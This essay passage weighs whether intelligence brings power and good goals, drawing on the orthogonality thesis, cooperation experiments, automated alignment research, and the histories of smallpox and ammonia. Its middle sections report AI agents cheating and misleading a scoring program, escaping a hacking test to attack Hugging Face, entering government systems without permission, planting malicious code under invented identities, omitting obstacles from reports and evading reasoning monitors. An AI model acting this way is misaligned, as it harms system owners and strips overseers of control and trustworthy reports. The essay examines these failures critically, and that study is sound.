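The distinction between capability and power explains why a high test score is a poor forecast of a system's effect on the world. Yudkowsky replies that capability can be used to gain power. Uranium in a reactor does not push the control rods back out, but an AI system with its own goals might try to get around restrictions. It could steal poorly defended computing power, or order custom proteins by sending DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory. How easily it could do this depends on how well people guard such things, which we can't predict from human evolution.

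People may also give AI systems power voluntarily. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people left a growing share of the code unreviewed as AI produced more of it. This took no deception, because review was slow and the company wanted the code. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with early humans can also be used against their conclusion. If tools and knowledge made humans powerful, an AI system with access to the same tools and knowledge already has much of what it needs to become powerful.

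### Storms and lost records

Some questions are beyond any mind because their answers depend on details too small to measure. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small error in today's measurements doubles at roughly regular intervals until the forecast is useless. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days. Measuring the whole atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely would add only about 20 days, and fewer in practice because the smallest errors grow fastest. Genewein and colleagues suggest that living organisms, economies and societies may also be impossible to simulate precisely enough to learn what they will do without waiting to see.

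Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. Engineers can't predict which day next year a storm will hit a harbour, but they can build a wall high enough for nearly any storm. A more intelligent system might gain a great deal by designing things that work whatever happens, and much less by trying to predict what will happen.

Other questions have answers that nobody recorded. No amount of reasoning will establish how the Fijian fish taboo began, unless some trace of its origin survives. But people have hardly exhausted the records they do have. For example, the enzyme system that Claude's agents reported was already in a DNA database. Nobody knows how much more such records contain, because finding out would require analysis that people haven't done.

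We can predict little about particular achievements from the known limits on a more capable system. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the cost of computation, the pace of experiments and several theorems of logic, but acknowledge that none of these makes it easy to tell whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. That depends on how ageing works, and biologists don't yet know enough about it to answer.

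## Whether greater intelligence can be directed toward good ends

Even if a superintelligence could work out how to cure ageing, it would do so only if it or whoever controlled it had that goal. The hopeful case for AI therefore depends on a claim about goals as well as ability.

Yudkowsky writes that someone who understood intelligence deeply enough could "create and shape that power." The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen promises much more in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He starts from the finding that more intelligent people tend to do better at school and at work, and infers that AI will improve nearly everything people do with their minds, from teaching children to commanding armies. He also argues that a computer program can't decide to turn on anybody, because it isn't alive and so has no wants.

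In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had high hopes for AI in medicine but saw no strong reason to think it would naturally favour democracy or peace in the same way. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he considers the dangers by asking readers to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. They might have hostile goals, or they might obey orders and so help terrorists or a dictator. Even if they only took part peacefully in the economy, they might put huge numbers of people out of work or change the world faster than anyone could adapt. He still thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

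The hopeful case can rest on any of three claims, which are easy to confuse:

1. Intelligence tends toward good ends by itself.
2. People can steer a more intelligent system toward the ends they choose.
3. The people who steer it will choose good ends.

Unless the first claim is reliably true, the hopeful case needs both of the others. The third claim also matters more if steering succeeds, because a system that does exactly what its owner wants is as useful to a dictator as to a hospital. Amodei's worries about jobs and rapid change would remain even if every owner meant well.

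Yudkowsky's promise depended on deep understanding, which AI companies do not have. Amodei, who runs one of them, says training a model is more like "growing" something than "building" it. People have evidently learned to create this intelligence before learning to shape it. Yudkowsky now expects disaster, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book arguing that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.

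### Clever minds with bad goals

The orthogonality thesis contradicts the first claim. Bostrom, who named the thesis, distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. More intelligence makes an agent better at choosing instrumental goals, but does not necessarily change its final goals. A superintelligence could, in principle, have the final goal of making as many paper clips as possible.

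A chess program shows how intelligence could be directed toward a chosen end. It predicts where each move may lead, scores the resulting positions with a function U, and picks the move with the best score. If a programmer replaces U with −U, the program looks ahead as well as before but picks moves that help it lose.

According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A superintelligence could therefore be devoted to human welfare or to making paper clips, so the thesis alone can't show that AI will probably be dangerous. People who believe it will be usually add that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system trained to achieve many goals will learn to seek power. Amodei thinks this argument is vague and rests on many hidden assumptions, and that some people mistake it for proof. In his company's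 research, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these instead of giving the model one new goal.

He worries more about messy failures, including disasters caused by a model's own moral reasoning. For example, a model might take moral ideas to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die because of how people treat animals.

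The philosopher David Chalmers contrasted two views of reason and values in a 2010 paper on superintelligence. On a view associated with David Hume, reason alone does not determine what anyone should want, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. On a view associated with Immanuel Kant, some moral values follow from rationality itself, so a sufficiently rational machine would come to hold them. Even if the Kantian view is correct, human interests might be outweighed if reason requires a machine to treat all thinking beings fairly and machines come to far outnumber people.

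The philosopher Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it cannot choose in advance where to get off. To justify themselves to their neighbours, people have to give reasons that others could accept, not just reasons of self-interest. So they appeal to rules that apply to everyone in the group, and then struggle to explain why those rules shouldn't also apply to outsiders. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker names this "escalator of reason" as one cause of a long decline in violence. He suggests that the abstract thinking behind the Flynn effect also helped people see things from others' point of view.

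The history is hard to interpret because wealth, schooling, trade and policing changed over the same centuries. Pinker's escalator is also hard to apply to machines, because it depends on reasoners who care about their own welfare and live among others who can help or hurt them. A superintelligence might have nothing to fear from us and no need to persuade us of anything. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker himself treats goals as separate from intelligence and concludes that a very clever machine need not want to conquer anyone, but the same reasoning implies that it need not want to be kind either.

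Another gap in the argument is that people can be convinced they have a duty and still not perform it. Singer has argued for half a century that if suffering is bad, the suffering of farm animals matters too. Many people who can't fault his reasoning still eat meat, and farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year.

Highly intelligent people can pursue terrible goals. The prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an IQ test to 21 of the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, and they averaged about 128. Leaders of most governments would probably also score well above average, so this result is weak evidence about whether intelligence makes people better or worse on the whole.

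In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the orthogonality thesis on different grounds. They argue that people who warn of catastrophe use "intelligence" in two senses, and that no single sense supports the whole warning. In their view, a system would need general intelligence to escape human control, and general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. But to keep making paper clips regardless, the system would need a merely instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to achieve its goals and never questions them.

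There is good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be too narrow-minded to think about ethics. But it could think about ethics very well and remain unmoved, as a swindler understands honesty well enough to imitate it. An agent reflecting on one of its goals has to judge that goal by something, and if it judges by its other goals, reflection could make it more consistent without making it kinder. A system that reasoned only about means would not necessarily be harmless either, since it could be very good at business, hacking and persuasion without ever considering what they are for.

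### Cooperation and kindness

Experiments offer some support for a link between reasoning and good behaviour. The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) gave people a reasoning test, split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups, and had each group play repeated games for money. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which betraying your partner always pays more in a single round, but both players earn more if they cooperate throughout.

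To see how cooperation can benefit both players, suppose that each gets 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 50 and the victim 12. After every round there is a three in four chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. If one player betrays in every round and the other responds by betraying from the second round on, the first can expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

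In the long run, the higher-scoring groups cooperated much more. The effect was strong in games where players had to give up a quick gain to avoid a larger loss later. The personality trait of agreeableness had only a temporary effect. These groups therefore seem to have cooperated mainly because they were better at pursuing their own long-term interests.

Such cooperation is valuable, and it may help to explain why Jones finds that higher test scores bring larger benefits to countries than to individuals. But it isn't benevolence, because the players owed nothing to anyone outside the game. Two companies that keep their prices high year after year are cooperating in much the same way, at their customers' expense. Each player in the experiment could also punish the other. A farmer, however intelligent, is not playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with his cattle, because they can do very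 little to him if he betrays them.

### Machines that correct machines

If intelligence doesn't reliably lead to good goals, people have to supply them. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, is an intellectual problem, so more capable AI might help solve it.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small AI model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned and tried again.

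The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

If a model told the truth in 60% of test cases and a method raised this to 80%, the method closed half the gap to 100%. For each kind of failure, the agents had to improve on three to five tests at once. The program combined the results by multiplying them together and taking a root, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. This mattered because agents that worked on only one test found methods that did not carry over to others.

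On all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on larger models too. On the seven failures for which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so agents could at least supply many ideas for people to refine.

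In the experiment most relevant to the future, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples.

These improvements are real but partial. In two of the team's runs on flattery, for example, the agents closed between a fifth and a third of the gap. Sonnet 5 was almost as capable as the model it was correcting, so we can infer little from the result about whether people or weak models could correct a far more capable system. Two of the three researchers work in Anthropic's own programmes, on Anthropic's models, so independent replication would be useful.

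A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the program that had to approve its plans. None of the 39 produced a method that the team reported. The monitor was a copy of Opus 4.8, like the agents, and could have missed tricks that they thought of, so the true rate of cheating may be higher.

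### Agents that went too far

That same summer, agents with ordinary assignments broke into other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026), from the Hong Kong news service etnet, cites a post by an OpenAI employee who works on agent safety. The employee wrote that the break-in showed how agents can exploit weaknesses to get past the limits set for them, and that the safety team had greatly increased its work.

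An Australian case is harder to dismiss as evidence about everyday use than the Hugging Face case, which arose in a test of hacking. According to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, citing Live Science, an OpenAI agent was researching government spending on health care in June when it ran into obstacles and got into a government statistics service, then three more government systems. The statistics service held overall totals and was separate from the systems with individual claims. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the authorities.

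The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking real actions without permission in 10 of 122 cybersecurity trials. In the worst cases, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. Some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as intended, which partly explains the behaviour. But employees are often given impossible tasks too, and they are supposed to say so when they can't finish one.

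The agents in these reports seem to have pursued the goals people had given them, but by means nobody had approved. Nothing in the reports suggests that they were seeking power. Steering a system therefore involves teaching it what not to do in pursuit of a goal, and a more capable agent has more ways to reach it.

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short at staying on task, asking for authorisation and communicating with users. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) describes the behaviour as "deceptive", a stronger word than Jain used. According to etnet, Jain said the model had gone backwards in two respects, and OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models after another escape.

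The cancellation can support either side. OpenAI had built a newer model that was harder to steer, but it found the problem in testing and gave up a valuable product as a result. How reassuring that is depends on whether tests keep revealing such problems.

By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the company's own safety report gives grounds for doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It more often showed signs of knowing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores to mean that developers are losing ground. The scores can't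 confirm that prediction, but if a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The successes and the failures mostly involved different kinds of problems. Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing tests could measure within minutes, whereas the agents in Australia and at Hugging Face went wrong during long tasks, in ways for which no standard test existed. The team expects this to become a general problem. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after days of work, so each experiment on it would take far longer than half an hour, and progress on alignment could fall behind capability.

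Growing use makes the problem harder, because the number of failures can rise even while steering improves steadily by any laboratory measure. Suppose agents overstep their limits in one task out of 10,000 and people give them a million tasks a day, which makes 100 incidents a day. If each year developers halve the rate and the number of tasks grows tenfold, there will be 500 incidents a day after one year and 2,500 after two.

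### A vaccine and a fertiliser

Even if developers learn to steer AI reliably, they, their customers and their governments would still have to choose good ends. Two older discoveries show what people did with a new power over nature that they could control reasonably well.

Yudkowsky lists the end of smallpox among the achievements of intelligence. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the world was not certified free of the disease until 1980. Europe and North America had eliminated it by the early 1950s. When the World Health Organization began its final campaign in 1967, smallpox still infected at least 10 million people a year, mostly in poor countries. The last natural case occurred in Somalia only ten years later.

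Smallpox was eradicated long after Jenner developed his vaccine, partly because eradication took money and organisation. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and supplied more than a billion doses of vaccine, even though an American led the campaign during the Cold War. New ideas also helped. A freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat, and a forked needle let each batch vaccinate about four times as many people. Health workers also learned to look for cases and vaccinate the people around them, which used far less vaccine than vaccinating everyone. The campaign succeeded once people had both the will to act and cheaper methods than Jenner's discovery alone had provided.

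The Soviet government, which had done as much as any other to eradicate smallpox, also secretly made smallpox into a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in its biological weapons programme who left for the United States in 1992, said the programme kept tons of the virus ready for use.

Nitrogen offers an even clearer example of one discovery with opposite uses. Crops need nitrogen, and although it makes up most of the air, plants can't use it in that form. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed how to combine it with hydrogen to make ammonia:

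N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃.

Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the German company BASF turned ammonia synthesis into an industrial process, and their first factory opened in 1913. Ammonia makes fertiliser, and factories can also convert it into the nitrates in explosives. When war broke out in 1914, the British navy cut Germany off from its supply of natural nitrates in Chile. The new process let Germany keep making explosives, and without it Germany might have had to stop fighting much sooner.

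Today, fertiliser from the same process helps to grow the food of roughly half the world's people. The chemistry was the same during the war, so how much good or harm it did depended on who ran the factories and what their governments wanted. Over the century, the process has probably saved many more lives than it has taken. That is encouraging, but it can't show that the next discovery will turn out as well, particularly if it could be used to kill people faster than its other uses could save them.

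Farmers also caused harm they didn't intend. Rain washes surplus fertiliser into rivers and seas, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen and kill fish. Even a perfectly controlled system used by decent people could have side effects like these.

### Problems that lack will

The environmental writer Bill McKibben thinks the hopeful authors have misjudged what is scarce. In *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient* (2023), he responds to the claim that AI will help to stop climate change by arguing that engineers with ordinary human brains have already made solar power, wind power and batteries cheap, and that people now need the compassion to install them quickly. In *A human environmentalism* (2026), he writes that the remaining barriers are "far more political than technological."

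Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, takes the opposite view. Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI," although he expects the world to burn a lot more fossil fuel over the next four or five years. He did not say which source of clean energy AI would improve. In *La superinteligencia no es la respuesta al cambio climático* (2026), Friedman imagines a superintelligence that costs $15 trillion to build and, when its makers ask for a plan to save the climate, repeats the plan their own researchers had already produced.

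Recent events fit McKibben's view. Countries did not need a more intelligent machine to know that emissions had to fall, yet *Switch to the Sun* (McKibben, 2026) reports that the UN climate talks in Antalya ended in November 2026 without an agreed text.

But the history of solar panels also suggests that intelligence, through better technology, can reduce the amount of goodwill a problem requires. When clean power was expensive, a country had to make large sacrifices to use it. After engineers cut its price, people who cared nothing about the climate began to buy it to save money. The forked needle similarly made it easier to vaccinate people against smallpox. Cheap ways to make clean steel or cement would further reduce the goodwill needed to address climate change. Goodwill alone can't solve other problems, such as Alzheimer's disease, because we don't yet know enough to solve them.

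McKibben grants that some people will die if drugs arrive later, but asks what the hurry is when the Sun will last for billions of years. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by one year led to 10 million deaths that new medicines would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 800, even without counting future generations. People who put the risk from AI at several per cent should therefore take the case for delay seriously. That case depends on somebody using the extra year to make AI safer, and a delay might make things worse if careful companies waited while reckless ones carried on.

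He also points out that people can choose not to build things they could, and cites the limits they have placed on nuclear and biological weapons. Such limits can fail badly, as when the Soviet smallpox programme broke a treaty that the Soviet Union had signed. But imperfect restraint can still be worthwhile, and countries have not fought a nuclear war since 1945.

McKibben disagrees with the optimists partly about which ends are good. He thinks struggling against our limits gives life much of its meaning, so a machine that removed them would take something away even if it worked as promised. He quotes a letter from leading mathematicians who say that years of training used to produce understanding and new questions as well as answers, while AI systems can increasingly deliver the answers alone. Someone waiting for a cancer drug will care mainly about the answer, while a mathematician may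 reasonably want something else from mathematics. We can't decide which of them is right by measuring output.

### Danger without bad intentions

Klotz is even more pessimistic, because he thinks general intelligence would endanger its owner even if every goal were good. A mind that can change its surroundings deeply and generally will be able to change them in ways it can't foresee, and every major ability has a destructive counterpart. Humans went from the first farms to nuclear weapons in little more than 10,000 years, and he fears that any intelligent species, or any well-aligned superintelligence, would endanger itself in the same way. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr had earlier concluded, late in life, that high intelligence may be a lethal mutation, according to *Are We Too Smart for Our Own Good?* (Heinberg, 2025).

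People can cause harm without malice. In the late 1920s, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues looked for a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in refrigerators and found chlorofluorocarbons, which are neither flammable nor poisonous. Decades later, chemists discovered that these gases were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. An AI system that faithfully carried out Midgley's wishes would have done the same damage unless it knew more about the upper atmosphere than he did.

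Yet the same story supports what Klotz calls the most compelling objection to his view. Two chemists raised the alarm in 1974, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. People used their intelligence to create the gases, and then to discover the danger and develop substitutes. Klotz replies that intelligent species seem to create dangers faster than they learn to control them, but he has evidence from only one species.

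His claim that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens its owner is also doubtful. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they depended on in winter. Three years later only 42 were left, and the herd eventually died out. This was one herd, not a whole species, but a species that lived only on that island would have gone extinct, and general intelligence would not have been the cause.

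Klotz measures success by how long a lineage lasts, but the result also depends on which groups he compares. Humans are a single species, while horseshoe crabs are a large group of related species, most of which are extinct. The matching group for humans would be something like the mammals, which have lasted more than 200 million years. He also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they breed slowly. But human hunting and farming are the greatest threat to most of those animals today, so the finding may reflect the danger of living near something more intelligent more than the danger of being intelligent.

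Survival matters a great deal, because an extinct species can't enjoy anything, but it is a poor measure of everything else. By that standard, a bacterial lineage that divides for two billion years has done better than a civilisation that abolishes smallpox and lasts for 10,000 years. Klotz accepts that understanding and moral reasoning may have value of their own, and asks whether that value outweighs the risk.

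The long-term danger depends on whether that risk stays constant. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, at about one in six over the next hundred years. He attributed almost all of that risk to human activities and put the chance of such a catastrophe from natural causes at only about one in 10,000. These are one careful person's guesses. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. If people halved it every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 70%. Klotz's conclusion depends on the risk staying roughly constant, and we can't tell from the fossil record whether it will.

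A well-aligned superintelligence would be dangerous in the way Klotz describes if its power to act grew faster than its ability to foresee the results. That might happen, but greater intelligence ought to improve foresight too, and people could limit what a system is allowed to do until they trusted its predictions. Klotz would put the burden of proof on those who want to build it. That seems fair when a mistake could be irreversible, although living like the horseshoe crab also has risks, such as asteroid impacts. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit by about half an hour, a first test of whether people could deflect one heading for Earth. If Ord is roughly right, however, asteroids are a tiny part of the danger, and a more intelligent system would mostly need to protect us from what people, and the system itself, might do.
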